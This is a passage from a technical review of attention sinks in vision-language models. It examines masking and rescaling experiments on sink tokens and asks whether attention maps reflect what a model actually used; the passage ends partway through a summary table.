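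One result appears at first to contradict these findings. In *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) masked the 10% of visual tokens with the highest attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and its TextVQA score fell by more than half. Like Kang and colleagues, they blocked only the text tokens' attention to the masked tokens, so the other visual tokens could still attend to them. Masking the 90% with the lowest attention made little difference.

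The two experiments remove different tokens. A tenth of 576 is about 58 tokens, several times the number of sinks. To rank them, Liu and colleagues took the highest attention that each visual token $i$ received from any text token $j$ in a layer $\ell$, then averaged over the $L$ layers:

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \max_j a^{\ell}_{ij}$$

A sink scores highly because it receives attention in nearly every layer. But a patch showing the letters on a shop sign can also score highly if one word of the question attends to it strongly in a few layers. The top tenth probably contains most of the sinks and dozens of patches that the model needs to read the sign. Fan and colleagues deleted only the sinks, and the TextVQA score did not change, so losing the other patches probably caused the collapse. Masking the rest of the top tenth but keeping the sinks would test this.

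High attention thus selects a mixture. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Liu and colleagues took the fifth of visual tokens with the highest attention and found that it included 28.8% of the tokens on small objects, where a random fifth would include 20%. They got a better selection by looking at how a token's attention varies with depth. If $p_\ell$ is the share of a token's total attention that falls in layer $\ell$, its entropy is

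$$-\sum_{\ell} p_\ell \log p_\ell$$

A token that receives equal attention in all 28 layers of this model has an entropy of about 3.3, while one that receives attention in only two layers has an entropy of at most 0.7. The fifth of tokens with the lowest entropy included 49.7% of the small-object tokens.

Liu and colleagues mask the tokens with the highest entropy. These should include sinks with steady attention, although the study did not identify sinks separately. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, the masking raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 55.6% to 60.5%. Masking the same number of random tokens gave 55.7%, and masking low-entropy tokens gave 53.2%. The result for random tokens is further reason to doubt that masking a few of them does serious damage.

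### Interpreting the missing effect

*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) contrasts two views in the literature. One is that sinks have a purely structural role. The other is that they carry meaningful content, and that sinks inherited from the vision encoder hold coarse information about the whole image. The removal experiments appear to favour the structural view, but removing an informative token might leave the scores unchanged for any of three reasons.

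Other tokens may carry the same information as the removed sink. Removal tests whether the decoder needs a token, not whether it normally uses it. LLaVA-1.5 might usually get the type of scene from an encoder sink and, when the sink is missing, infer it from the sofa, lamp and carpet. This redundancy is plausible because deleting 30% of the image lowers performance only modestly, which shows that the tokens share much of their information.

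The questions may also not require the information that sinks contain. Luo and colleagues' probes of sinks did best on properties of the whole photograph, such as its brightness, and poorly on location. Neo and colleagues asked about small objects, and both their study and its successor excluded photographs in which the model could guess the object from its surroundings. These filters suit a study of object recognition, but they remove the cases where a summary of the scene would help most. MME includes counting and scene recognition, and its total fell to 1,488 when Fan and colleagues deleted only the decoder sinks. That is weak evidence of a loss, since the total rose to 1,525 when they kept the sinks unchanged and skipped one MLP for all the other visual tokens. Separate scores for the counting and scene questions would be more informative.

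Finally, another token may take over as the sink. When Fan and colleagues deleted the decoder sinks, the attention moved to text sinks in the system instructions, and *VisiPruner* reports the same for an example image. Fan and colleagues also tried keeping the decoder sinks but skipping the MLP that gives them their massive activations. The average was again 52.8, so LLaVA-1.5 works well without strong visual sinks as long as it has a text sink. This is little evidence about whether it needs a sink at all. In OpenCLIP, where zeroing the register neurons removed the high-norm tokens without a substitute, accuracy fell by 15.7 points.

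Swapping sinks between images, as Parodi and colleagues did with registers, would avoid several of these problems. For example, the decoder could receive a photograph of three apples with the sinks from a photograph of five. The sinks would keep their norms, positions and most of the attention they receive, and only their content would be wrong for the image. If the model then counted five apples, it would have to be using that content, even if deleting the sinks had made no difference.

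## Rescaling attention to and from sink tokens

When a researcher masks a sink, softmax spreads the freed attention over all the remaining tokens. Rescaling methods let the researcher choose how much attention the sinks lose or gain, and which tokens that attention goes to or comes from. Several of these methods raise benchmark scores, even though masking or deleting visual sinks in LLaVA-1.5 hardly changed its scores.

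### Moving attention to the rest of the image

Kang and colleagues concluded from their masking experiment that the attention to sinks is surplus, and developed Visual Attention Redistribution (VAR) to move it to other visual tokens. VAR edits the attention weights during inference and needs no training.

It begins by selecting heads separately for each text token. A head must give at least 20% of that token's attention to the image, and enough of this must go to visual tokens that are not sinks. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of visual tokens and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all sinks, both text and visual, the visual non-sink ratio for text token $i$ is

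$$r_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{V} \setminus \mathcal{S}} \alpha_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{V}} \alpha_{ij}}$$

VAR edits the head if $r_i$ is at least 0.8 on general question sets, 0.5 on hallucination tests and 0.9 on tests of detailed visual understanding. In these heads, it takes a share $p$ of the attention to every sink and divides it among the other visual tokens in proportion to their existing weights:

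$$\Omega_i = p \sum_{j \in \mathcal{S}} \alpha_{ij}, \qquad \alpha'_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} + \Omega_i \cdot \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\sum_{m \in \mathcal{V} \setminus \mathcal{S}} \alpha_{im}} \;\text{ for } j \in \mathcal{V} \setminus \mathcal{S}$$

Each sink keeps a fraction $1-p$ of its attention weight and the rest goes to other tokens, so the weights still sum to one. Kang and colleagues set $p$ to 0.6 throughout and left the last layer unedited.

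Suppose a head divides a text token's attention as in the second column below. The image receives 0.30, of which 0.26 goes to ordinary visual tokens, so $r_i$ is 0.87 and the head qualifies on a general question set. VAR moves 60% of the 0.54 on the sinks, or 0.324.

| Token group | Attention before | Attention after |
|---|---|---|
| Text sink | 0.50 | 0.200 |
| Visual sinks | 0.04 | 0.016 |
| Other visual tokens | 0.26 | 0.584 |
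| Other text tokens | 0.20 | 0.200 |

Every ordinary visual token now has about 2.25 times its former weight. The ratios between these weights stay the same, so VAR makes a head draw more strongly on the patches it already attended to but cannot redirect it from the wrong object to the right one. In this example, 0.30 of the 0.324 came from the text sink.

Kang and colleagues tested VAR on six models, and every reported score improved. The table shows scores in percent for two of them.

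| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B | With VAR | Qwen2-VL-7B | With VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 78.5 | 78.6 | 82.5 | 82.8 |
| GQA (objects and relations) | 62.0 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.7 |
| VizWiz (photographs by blind users) | 50.0 | 53.7 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 58.2 | 58.6 | 84.3 | 84.9 |
| POPE (presence of objects) | 84.8 | 85.9 | 87.5 | 88.2 |
| MMVP (images that CLIP confuses) | 3.3 | 9.3 | 52.1 | 55.6 |
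| CV-Bench 2D (counting and position) | 56.8 | 57.6 | 63.5 | 63.6 |

Most of the gains are small, and the paper gives no margins of error. The largest is on MMVP, which has 300 images grouped in pairs. If the score counts pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 5 correct pairs to 14. Kang and colleagues chose the settings on a random tenth of a few benchmarks and then reported scores on the full benchmarks, including that tenth. This probably inflates the scores only slightly, since they used the same settings for every benchmark of a given type.

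### Why editing every head fails

When Kang and colleagues applied the redistribution to all heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B, its scores on POPE, MME and MM-Vet fell to 0.0. The answer to half of POPE's yes/no questions is "yes", so a model that guessed without using the image would still score about 50%. A score of zero means that the model no longer produced usable answers.

This can be reconciled with the finding that masking visual sinks in every head did little harm. Masking left the text sink alone, whereas in many heads most of the attention VAR redistributes comes from the text sink. Suppose a head gives the text sink 0.90 of a token's attention, ordinary visual tokens 0.01 and other text 0.09. On the no-operation account, this head is idle. Redistribution moves 0.54 from the text sink to the ordinary visual tokens, raising their share from 0.01 to 0.55. The head then adds a lot of image content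 to a text token that previously got almost none from it. If this happens in hundreds of heads, it could easily destroy the model's ability to write a sentence.

The collapse is therefore evidence that in some heads, attention to sinks isn't surplus. It is only weak evidence about visual sinks, because the experiment did not separate them from the text sink.

The head selection has some independent support. Kang and colleagues blocked text tokens from attending to the image in only the selected heads, and POPE scores fell further than when they blocked this attention in random heads. Blocking it in the heads that VAR rejects had little effect. The rejected heads evidently supply little of the image information that POPE requires, which fits the idea that many of them are idle or process text.

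### Scaling keys by group

VAR always takes attention away from sinks. Choi and colleagues tested changes in both directions with a method they call key gating. They multiplied the keys of encoder sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B by one coefficient and the keys of all other visual tokens, including decoder sinks, by another. If token $j$ has the coefficient $c_j$, its attention score becomes

$$s'_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot (c_j k_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}} = c_j\, s_{ij}$$

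They edited one layer at a time, using the same coefficients in every head, and tried eleven settings from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. They tested on MMStar, which has six question categories, and CV-Bench, which has four.

For fine-grained perception, one of the MMStar categories, the best setting raised accuracy by up to 6.49 points. For coarse perception, which concerns the image as a whole, every setting tested lowered accuracy. Choi and colleagues grouped the layers into blocks of four, and the smallest loss for each block ranged from 1.87 to 4.27 points. They conclude that sinks help with global questions but hinder local ones, and that the default balance already suits coarse perception.

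For each category and layer, Choi and colleagues picked the best of the eleven settings by its score on the test questions themselves, which favours lucky results. They describe the resulting gains as an upper bound. If all eleven settings were equally good and their scores varied independently by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score would still be about 3 points above their shared mean on average. Neighbouring settings are similar, which reduces this bias, but choosing the best of four layers in each block increases it.

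Low starting scores also make the largest gains hard to interpret. The unedited model scored 24.7% on fine-grained perception, about what guessing among four options would give. It scored 17.2% on science and technology, where the best-case gain was 12.02 points. An edit can raise such scores by changing how the model guesses or formats its answers, without improving its perception. The gain on CV-Bench depth questions does not have this problem, since it was up to 6.17 points from a starting score of 67.0%.

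Another problem is that the two coefficients always sum to 1. The unedited model, with coefficients of (1, 1), is therefore not among the eleven settings, and every setting weakens at least some visual keys. Even (0.5, 0.5) does not preserve the default balance. If a sink's score is 5 higher than an ordinary token's, the sink receives $e^5$, or about 148, times as much attention. Halving both keys halves the difference in scores, which reduces the ratio to $e^{2.5}$, or about 12. At (1, 0), every ordinary visual token has a score of zero, so the head attends to them all equally. The loss in coarse perception could therefore come from weaker visual keys in general rather than from a change in how attention divides between sinks and other tokens.

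Choi and colleagues repeated the sweep at seven layers of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a stronger model that scores 61.9% on MMStar, compared with 33.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The best-case gains were much smaller, at most about 3 points, but the best layers still differed between categories.

### A gate that chooses its own coefficients

Users can't pick the best of eleven settings without already knowing the right answer, so Choi and colleagues trained a small network, Layer-wise Sink Gating, to set the coefficients for each input. It takes the final token's hidden state at one layer and outputs two numbers that sum to 1, which scale the keys in the next layer. They trained it on 10,000 general examples with the ordinary next-word objective and kept the rest of the model frozen.

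| Edit at layer 10 of LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMStar (points) | CV-Bench (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of eleven settings for each category | +2.1 | +4.0 |
| Learned gate | +0.7 | +2.1 |
| Learned gate, decoder sinks against the rest | +1.1 | +1.8 |
| LoRA with the same number of parameters | +0.7 | −5.3 |

The learned gate gained about a third as much as the best-case settings on MMStar and about half as much on CV-Bench. Its scores are more realistic because it did not use the test answers, although layer 10 was the best of 32 layers on the same benchmarks. LoRA, a standard method that adds small trainable matrices to a frozen layer, did as well on MMStar but much worse on CV-Bench, so extra parameters alone do not explain the gain.

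The gate's learned coefficients are more informative than the scores. On counting and spatial relation questions, the gate at layer 10 gave encoder sinks a coefficient of about 0.05 and the other visual tokens about 0.95, so it weakened the sinks' keys and left the rest almost unchanged. This avoids much of the ambiguity in the sweep. Counting accuracy rose by 2.54 points, even though probes had found the greatest advantage for sinks on counting.

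At layer 2, by contrast, the gate stayed close to its initial value of (0.5, 0.5) for every kind of question, yet accuracy on spatial relations fell by 16 points and accuracy on science and technology rose by 10. Halving all the visual keys in one early layer can evidently change accuracy substantially without any learned preference between sinks and other tokens.

The similar results for encoder sinks and decoder sinks suggest that the exact choice of sinks hardly matters at layer 10. They don't show whether the tokens have to be sinks, so a gate for a random group of visual tokens would be a useful control.

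### Giving encoder sinks more weight

Luo and colleagues propose the opposite, that the decoder should make more use of encoder sinks. In an experiment on 600 questions, they gave the decoder either only the encoder sinks or only the other visual tokens. With only the sinks, the decoder did well on questions that required an overall impression of a simple image, while removing the sinks helped on questions about local details in complex images.

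Their simplest method, sink-to-the-front, moves the encoder sinks to the start of the visual tokens so that all the ordinary visual tokens can attend to them and use the summary they contain. Otherwise, the causal mask prevents visual tokens that come before a sink from attending to it. The method needs no training, but its gains were small. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, six models gained between 0.2 and 1.8 points. The average over four general benchmarks rose by 0.02 to 0.42 points.

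A second method, DIYSink, changes the architecture by using one projector for the encoder sinks and another for the remaining tokens, so a single network does not have to map two very different kinds of vector. It then adjusts the two groups for each question. In one version, the model reasons about the type of image and question, then keeps the sinks, the other tokens or both. In the other version, which the table shows, a small network takes the question as input and multiplies each group by a learned weight.

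| Model | General average, before | With DIYSink | MathVista, before | With DIYSink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 56.55 | 56.59 | 26.0 | 26.6 |
| TinyLLaVA with Phi-2 | 48.55 | 54.34 | 25.9 | 27.4 |
| TinyLLaVA with Qwen2.5-3B | 70.22 | 71.65 | 30.4 | 33.1 |

The large gain for the Phi-2 model comes mostly from the projectors. Its MME score rose from 1,455 to 1,679 with two projectors alone, and to 1,682 with reweighting added. On ScienceQA, the two projectors alone scored slightly higher than the complete method. These results support handling encoder sinks separately, but they are weak evidence for changing their weight. The compared models were also trained separately, and no control divided the tokens between two projectors at random.

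Choi and colleagues also point out that the first decoder layer normalises tokens before computing their keys, which almost entirely cancels any weights applied at the projector. DIYSink's weights can therefore affect attention scores only indirectly, in later layers.

### Changing the competition between other tokens

VAR keeps the ratios between ordinary visual tokens fixed. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Token*, present a method called SHRINK that changes them. It uses the direction of the text sink's key as a reference. If $u$ is that direction with length 1, then $k_j \cdot u$ measures how far token $j$'s key points along it, and SHRINK removes a fraction $\beta$ of this component from every key:

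$$k'_j = k_j - \beta\,(k_j \cdot u)\,u$$

If a query also points along $u$, as most do, tokens with a larger component in that direction lose more of their score, so ordinary tokens can gain or lose attention relative to each other. SHRINK makes this edit only while the model generates its answer, and only in heads that give at least 20% of their attention to the image or at least 20% to the question.

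Average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose by 5.1 points in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and 2.7 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but by only 0.5 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.8 in Gemma-3-4B. Zhu and colleagues chose $\beta$ on validation questions and reported scores on different ones, which makes these gains more reliable than best-case results. They counted an answer as wrong if the model did not finish or did not state its choice in an accepted form, so some of the improvement could come from better-formed answers. LLaVA-OneVision-7B gained most on VSR, a set of true/false statements about spatial relations, where its original score of 42.6% was below chance.

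In a separate run on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, using the text sink's key as the direction of the edit raised the average by 4.57 points, while random directions changed it by less than half a point. On five of the benchmarks, editing only the sink's own key raised the average by 2.4 points, compared with 3.9 for editing all keys. The sink's share of attention is apparently only part of the problem that SHRINK corrects.

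*RAR* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2026) works with whole heads instead of tokens. Kan and colleagues observe that middle decoder layers sometimes give better answers than the final ones, and attribute this to later heads concentrating on uninformative background again. Their method keeps the heads that attend to relevant parts of the image, thins out the sink heads and retains a shared head for global context. They report gains on 20 benchmarks and 10.3% faster inference. Unlike VAR applied to every head, RAR does not force image content into idle heads.

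Sinks may also be useful during decoding. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (Yoo, Jang and Chung) presents OutRo, a method for models that process several kinds of input. According to Zhu and colleagues, OutRo exploits the information in sinks, and the paper finds that setting coordinates of the sink's key to zero can reduce performance.

### Harmful sinks or too little attention to the image?

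VAR moves attention from sinks to the image, so a higher score could come from either the loss or the gain. Kang and colleagues took the same share of attention from the sinks each time but varied which tokens received it. The unedited model's accuracy on POPE was 84.8%. Accuracy rose to 85.9% when ordinary visual tokens received the attention and to 85.3% when visual and text tokens shared it, but fell to 70.0% when only text tokens received it. Taking attention from sinks therefore helped only when the image received at least some of it.

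Visual sinks can also account for only a small part of the extra attention. In a head with a visual non-sink ratio of $r$, moving 60% of the visual sinks' attention multiplies the weights of the other visual tokens by

$$1 + 0.6 \cdot \frac{1 - r}{r}$$

On MMVP, where LLaVA-1.5-7B improved most, VAR requires a ratio of at least 0.9, so attention taken from the visual sinks could have raised attention to the other visual tokens by at most 7%. For general questions, the threshold is 0.8 and the limit is 15%. Any increase beyond these limits came from the text sink.

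Visual contrastive decoding, which leaves attention unchanged, can produce larger gains than VAR. It runs the model on the original image and on a distorted copy, then favours words that are more likely given the original. In Kang and colleagues' own comparison, it raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's GQA score from 62.0 to 66.2, while VAR alone raised it to 63.5 and the two together raised it to 67.1. The model apparently uses the image too little, and redirecting sink attention is one of several ways to compensate.

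However, Zhu and colleagues found that SHRINK increased image attention more in Gemma-3-4B than in Qwen2.5-VL-3B but improved Gemma's accuracy less. The gain in accuracy must therefore also depend on which patches receive the attention.

The learned gate at layer 10 is better evidence that visual sinks can interfere, because it weakened the encoder sinks' keys and hardly changed the others. But the freed attention went to other tokens, which could also explain the benefit. VAR could help separate these explanations if researchers took the same amount of attention from different sources, such as the text sink, the visual sinks or ordinary text tokens, and always gave it to the same visual tokens. If the source made no difference, the gain would come from more attention to the image. The visual sinks would probably have been doing some harm if taking attention from them helped more than taking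 it from the other sources.

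## Comparing attention maps with other evidence of what a model used

Taking attention away from sinks can completely change a model's attention map, even if it may hardly change the model's answers. An attention map colours each patch of an image by how much attention it receives, and readers tend to assume that the model used the brightest patches. Several studies have checked this assumption against evidence other than attention, such as object outlines or how an answer changes when part of the image is removed.

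### Making an attention map

In an encoder, the usual map shows how much the [CLS] token attends to each patch in the last layer, averaged over heads. A decoder offers more choices, because any text token in any layer can attend to the image. Zhang and colleagues take one layer at a time and average over its $H$ heads and all the question tokens $\mathcal{Q}$. They then divide by the total for all the visual tokens $\mathcal{V}$:

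$$a_j = \frac{1}{H\,|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{h}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{Q}} \alpha^{h}_{ij}, \qquad r_j = \frac{a_j}{\sum_{m \in \mathcal{V}} a_m}$$

Each visual token gets one number, $r_j$, its share of the attention to the image. The map shows these numbers in their original grid, stretched over the photograph.

What an attention map shows can depend on the layer it comes from. *SAGE* (2026) compares maps for three prompts and finds that those from the early and final decoder layers highlight nearly the same regions each time, while those from the middle layers change with the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers. At layer 30, where its sinks are strongest, the most-attended visual token was never on the object the question was about. At the best layer, it was on the object in 80% of V* images, without any correction for sinks.

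A sink also affects the colours of an attention map, because plotting software usually gives the brightest colour to the largest value. If a sink receives 25% of the attention to the image and the brightest patch of a dog receives 2%, the dog appears at only 8% of the colour scale, barely different from the grass. A logarithmic scale would make the dog visible again without changing the model, but it would not help a program that crops the image around the most-attended patch, because the sink would still receive the most attention.

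### Encoder maps and object outlines

Jiang and colleagues tested whether encoder maps match object outlines. They averaged the [CLS] token's attention over the last layer's heads, split each map into object and background, and compared the result with hand-drawn outlines for 4,276 ImageNet photographs. Scores are percentages, and mean average precision (mAP) measures how well the map ranks object pixels above background pixels.

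| Encoder | Mean IoU | Pixel accuracy | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 34.7 | 76.0 | 79.2 |
| OpenCLIP with a test-time register | 40.0 | 74.2 | 82.1 |
| DINOv2 | 38.3 | 87.6 | 80.6 |
| DINOv2 with a test-time register | 38.9 | 87.6 | 81.1 |
| DINOv2 with trained registers | 33.9 | 91.4 | 79.0 |

Moving the high norms into a test-time register raised OpenCLIP's mean IoU by 5.3 points. A sink can lower this score even if it covers only one patch. Suppose a patch counts as part of the object when its attention is above the map's average. If a sink takes half the attention, a dog patch that had 1.5 times the average drops to 0.75 times and is left out of the segmentation.

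DINOv2 barely improved with a test-time register. The version with trained registers had the lowest mean IoU of all five encoders but the highest pixel accuracy, 91.4%. If 91.4% of all pixels were correct, the mean IoU over object and background would be at least 45.7%. The reported mean IoU is lower, so the paper must define at least one of the two scores differently. The version with trained registers also has different weights from the one without, so the registers may not be the cause of the lower mean IoU.

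A perfect score would show only that the attention map matches the object's outline, not which patches the model used. Shi and colleagues found that vision transformers often represent an object through background patches. An accurate map of the patches such a model used would highlight the background and score badly.

### The objection that registers hide the source of the output

Darcet and colleagues presented cleaner last-layer attention maps as one of the benefits of training with registers. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, argue that these maps are cleaner without being more faithful. Readers of an attention map usually assume that the [CLS] token forms its summary by averaging the patches, with the attention weights showing how much each patch contributes. In a model with registers, the attention output has two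 parts:

$$o_{\mathrm{CLS}} = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} \alpha_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} \alpha_j v_j$$

The map shows only the weights in the first sum. If most of the output comes from the second sum, the map can look sensible but explain little of the output.

Lappe and Giese measured both parts in the released DINOv2 models with registers. In the last layer of the Small and Base models, [CLS] attended mainly to patches. In the Large and giant models, it attended more to registers, and for some images in the giant model, it gave almost no attention to patches.

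Since a large attention weight can still produce a small contribution, they also changed the last layer so that [CLS] could draw only on patches or only on registers. They compared each result with the normal output using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of features place the same images close together. If $X$ and $Y$ each contain one row of features per image, with the average row subtracted, then:

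$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\,\mathrm{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}$$

A value of 1 means the two sets have the same pattern of similarities between images. In the Small and Base models, the patch-only output matched the normal output almost perfectly. In the larger models the two no longer matched closely, and in the giant model the register-only output was closer to the normal output than the patch-only output was. Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on the normal output, using one photograph per ImageNet class. It performed poorly on the patch-only output of the Large and giant models.

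In one example from the giant model, the attention map is free of artifacts, but the patches' contribution is almost perpendicular to the layer's total attention output (cosine similarity −0.0092). Lappe and Giese note that the disconnect is not this large for every image.

Leaving out registers does not solve the problem, because [CLS] also carries its earlier state forward through the residual stream. In the giant model without registers, this earlier state dominated the final output, and [CLS] was already very similar to its final form one layer before the end. Lappe and Giese therefore recommend designing encoders without registers or a [CLS] token in the hidden layers. They favour constraining the patch tokens directly to prevent high norms, as Wang and colleagues did in fine-tuning.

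This is a strong objection to last-layer maps of large DINOv2 models, but it does not mean that the patches are unimportant, because any information the registers hold about a dog must have come from patches in earlier layers. The objection does not apply to DINOv2 Small and Base, where Lappe and Giese found no disconnect. They did not test encoders trained on captions.

It is less certain how much the giant model needs its registers. In Sun and colleagues' test, replacing the registers with their averages over many images did not change the model's ImageNet accuracy. [CLS] may have collected enough information directly from patches in earlier layers to classify images without the registers. Lappe and Giese's result is compatible with this explanation, because their comparison between patches and registers left out the residual stream. Either way, the last layer's patch weights are a poor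 guide to where the output came from.

### Encoder artifacts in decoder maps

High-norm tokens can also distort maps of the decoder's attention. For LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, Jiang and colleagues averaged the attention from the answer token to the visual tokens over all decoder layers and heads. The resulting maps had bright spots where the encoder had high-norm patches, and adding a test-time register to the encoder removed them. In one example, the cleaner map showed that the decoder attended to the wrong person when asked about the man closest to the camera.

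Jiang and colleagues showed this improvement only in example images. They did not measure whether the cleaner decoder maps located objects better or predicted which patches affected the answer. Their edit acts only on the encoder, so it does not directly target decoder sinks.

### Measuring each token's effect on the answer

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, compared attention with the effect of removing visual tokens. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to name the main object in COCO photographs and used 200 photographs that it answered correctly. For each one, they ran the model 10,000 times, each time replacing the keys and values of a random 75% of the visual tokens with averages from other photographs. They then fitted a linear model to the score of the correct answer:

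$$\hat{\pi}(v) = \sum_j \theta_j v_j + b$$

Here $v_j$ is 1 if token $j$ was intact and 0 if it was replaced, so $\theta_j$ estimates how much the token contributes. Replacing tokens in large groups helps reveal contributions that redundancy between tokens would otherwise hide.

The correlation between a token's attention and its estimated contribution was 0.70, so attention accounted for about half of the variation in estimated contribution. Many tokens with high attention contributed little. Only some of the tokens on the object and a few on the background mattered.

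An ordinary attention map would probably do worse than the one Kim and colleagues made, because they weighted each head and text token by its measured importance before adding up the attention. In a separate test, they found no significant correlation between how much a head attended to the image and how much it contributed to the answer. A simple average over heads therefore includes many that attend strongly to the image but contribute little.

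Kim and colleagues suggest that some of the unimportant high-attention tokens are sinks and others hold information that doesn't help name the object. They did not test how many belong to each group. The important background tokens may hold a summary of the image, as Darcet and colleagues found for high-norm patches. If so, removing every sink from a map could also remove a few tokens that the model used.

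*AnswerMap* (2026) reports a larger mismatch in Qwen3-VL-4B. It asked the model to point at a described object and measured how highly each map ranked that location (AUC, where 0.5 is chance). It then used grey to cover the eighth of the image that each map ranked highest, and counted how many correct answers about text in photographs changed.

| Map | Agreement with pointing (AUC) | Answers changed (%) |
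|---|---|---|
| Attention, selected layer | 0.380 | 18.8 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.464 | 18.3 |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 0.656 | 36.8 |
| Covering one cell at a time | 0.649 | 48.8 |
| Asking about separate strips | 0.824 | 53.4 |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2 |

The paper proposes the strip method, which involves showing the model one horizontal or vertical strip at a time, asking whether the object is in it, and combining the answers into a grid. Attention was better than chance at locating text the model needed, but far worse than methods that measure changes in the answer. On GQA, a set of general questions, covering the regions with the most attention in the selected layer changed 3.0% of answers, compared with 4.5% for random regions.

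Sinks explain only a small part of the low agreement with pointing. Even among 200 visual tokens, five sinks that outranked the right location would lower the AUC by only about 0.025. The choice of layer may matter more. The paper's "best" layer, chosen on a sample of the same dataset, scored below the last layer, so the selection must have used a different criterion or been unreliable. In a version of the same model, Zhang and colleagues found a layer where the most-attended token was on the object in 82% of V* images.

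### Removing sinks by editing their keys

Zhang and colleagues developed a way to remove decoder sinks from the map. They flag visual tokens whose keys are similar to the text sink's key, then change only the part of each flagged key that points in the text sink's direction. If $u$ is that direction with length 1, the edit is

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \left(k_j \cdot u - \mathrm{median}_{m \in \mathcal{V}}(k_m \cdot u)\right)u$$

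The edited key has the same component along $u$ as a typical visual token's key, so the token no longer attracts attention through this direction. The token keeps its content because its value is unchanged. If more than 2% of a layer's visual tokens qualify, the method does not edit that layer, because the similarity is probably a property of the whole image.

The table shows the results on V* for four models with strong visual sinks, in percent before and after the edit.

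| Model | Largest share of image attention | Images with top token on the object | Text sink's share of attention | Answers that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25 → 4 | 0 → 47 | 57 → 67 | 99 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24 → 5 | 0 → 41 | 54 → 68 | 98 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34 → 5 | 0 → 72 | 44 → 65 | 94 |
| Pixtral-12B | 57 → 2 | 0 → 16 | 40 → 51 | 97 |

The object becomes the brightest part of the map because the sinks are no longer brighter, not because it receives more attention. Accuracy changed by at most three points, which is plausible because the sinks supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention output's length at the layer where they were strongest.

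Zhang and colleagues describe the visual sinks' attention as "borrowed" from the text sink because it returns there when the visual sinks are removed, but softmax would largely do this anyway. If a head gives 60% of its attention to the text sink, 20% to visual sinks and 20% to everything else, removing the visual sinks sends three quarters of the freed attention to the text sink. The models' unchanged answers are better evidence that they don't need the visual sinks.

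A simpler correction is to delete the brightest tokens from the finished map. In Qwen3-VL-8B, when every token with more than 100 times an equal share of attention was deleted, the brightest remaining token was on the object in 20% of images, compared with 45% for the key edit. Both figures are averages over the upper half of the layers. In InternVL3.5-2B, which has no strong visual sinks in those layers, 86% of the tokens above this threshold were on the object, so deleting them made the map worse.

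The key edit failed to clean the maps of the Gemma-4 models, where visual sinks dominate the output of some layers, and it changed their answers more. In Qwen3-VL-2B, it lowered accuracy from 68% to 61%. Most of the loss disappeared when Zhang and colleagues left the first quarter of the layers unedited.

### Using the cleaned map to choose a crop

Zhang and colleagues then used the cleaned map to choose which part of the image to show the model again. Before the model starts its answer, a separate run with edited keys produces the map, and the method selects the window with the most attention, which is a third as wide and a third as tall as the image. The model runs unedited while it generates its answer. When its next-word prediction first becomes uncertain, the method inserts an enlarged crop of the window from the original photograph.

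The second look raised accuracy in 39 of 40 model-benchmark combinations, with an average gain of 4.3 points across all 40. Zhang and colleagues also tested crops chosen from the original map in 28 of the combinations, where the average gain was 4.1 points with the cleaned map and 2.9 with the original. Models without strong sinks gained about the same with either map, as expected if the difference came from removing sinks.

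In Qwen3-VL-8B, the crop based on the cleaned map contained the object in 90% of cases on V*, compared with 22% for the original map. Yet the cleaned map raised accuracy by only 1.6 points more than the original did, or three questions out of 191, probably because the model had already seen these images in enough detail. On the larger images of HR-Bench 4K, accuracy rose by 4.1 points with the cleaned map and 0.8 with the original.

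These results show that the map can find a useful region, but not that the model used that region for its original answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that deep layers often attend to the right evidence even when the answer is wrong, so a model can attend to evidence without using it.

### Which corrections have been validated

Covering the highlighted patches and asking the same question again tests more directly whether the model used them. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) did this with the attention map of a visual grounder, a component that selects image regions for the model. Covering the regions highlighted by the map lowered accuracy on V* from 83.8% to 36.5%, while covering the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%.

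How a map looks is much weaker evidence of what the model used. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.001) between how concentrated a map was and whether the answer was correct. Covering the 30% of patches with the most attention still lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points, so the model can nevertheless depend on the patches it attends to.

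Zhang and colleagues came closest to such a test of the key edit when they used each map to choose which visual tokens to keep from partway through Qwen3-VL-8B onward. Accuracy stayed at 73% with either map, even when they kept only a quarter of the tokens, so the test could not show which map was more faithful.

Of the corrections below, the key edit has the best evidence that it helps locate objects, but none has been shown to reflect more accurately what the model used.

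| Correction | Evidence that it locates objects better | Evidence that it shows what the model used |
|---|---|---|
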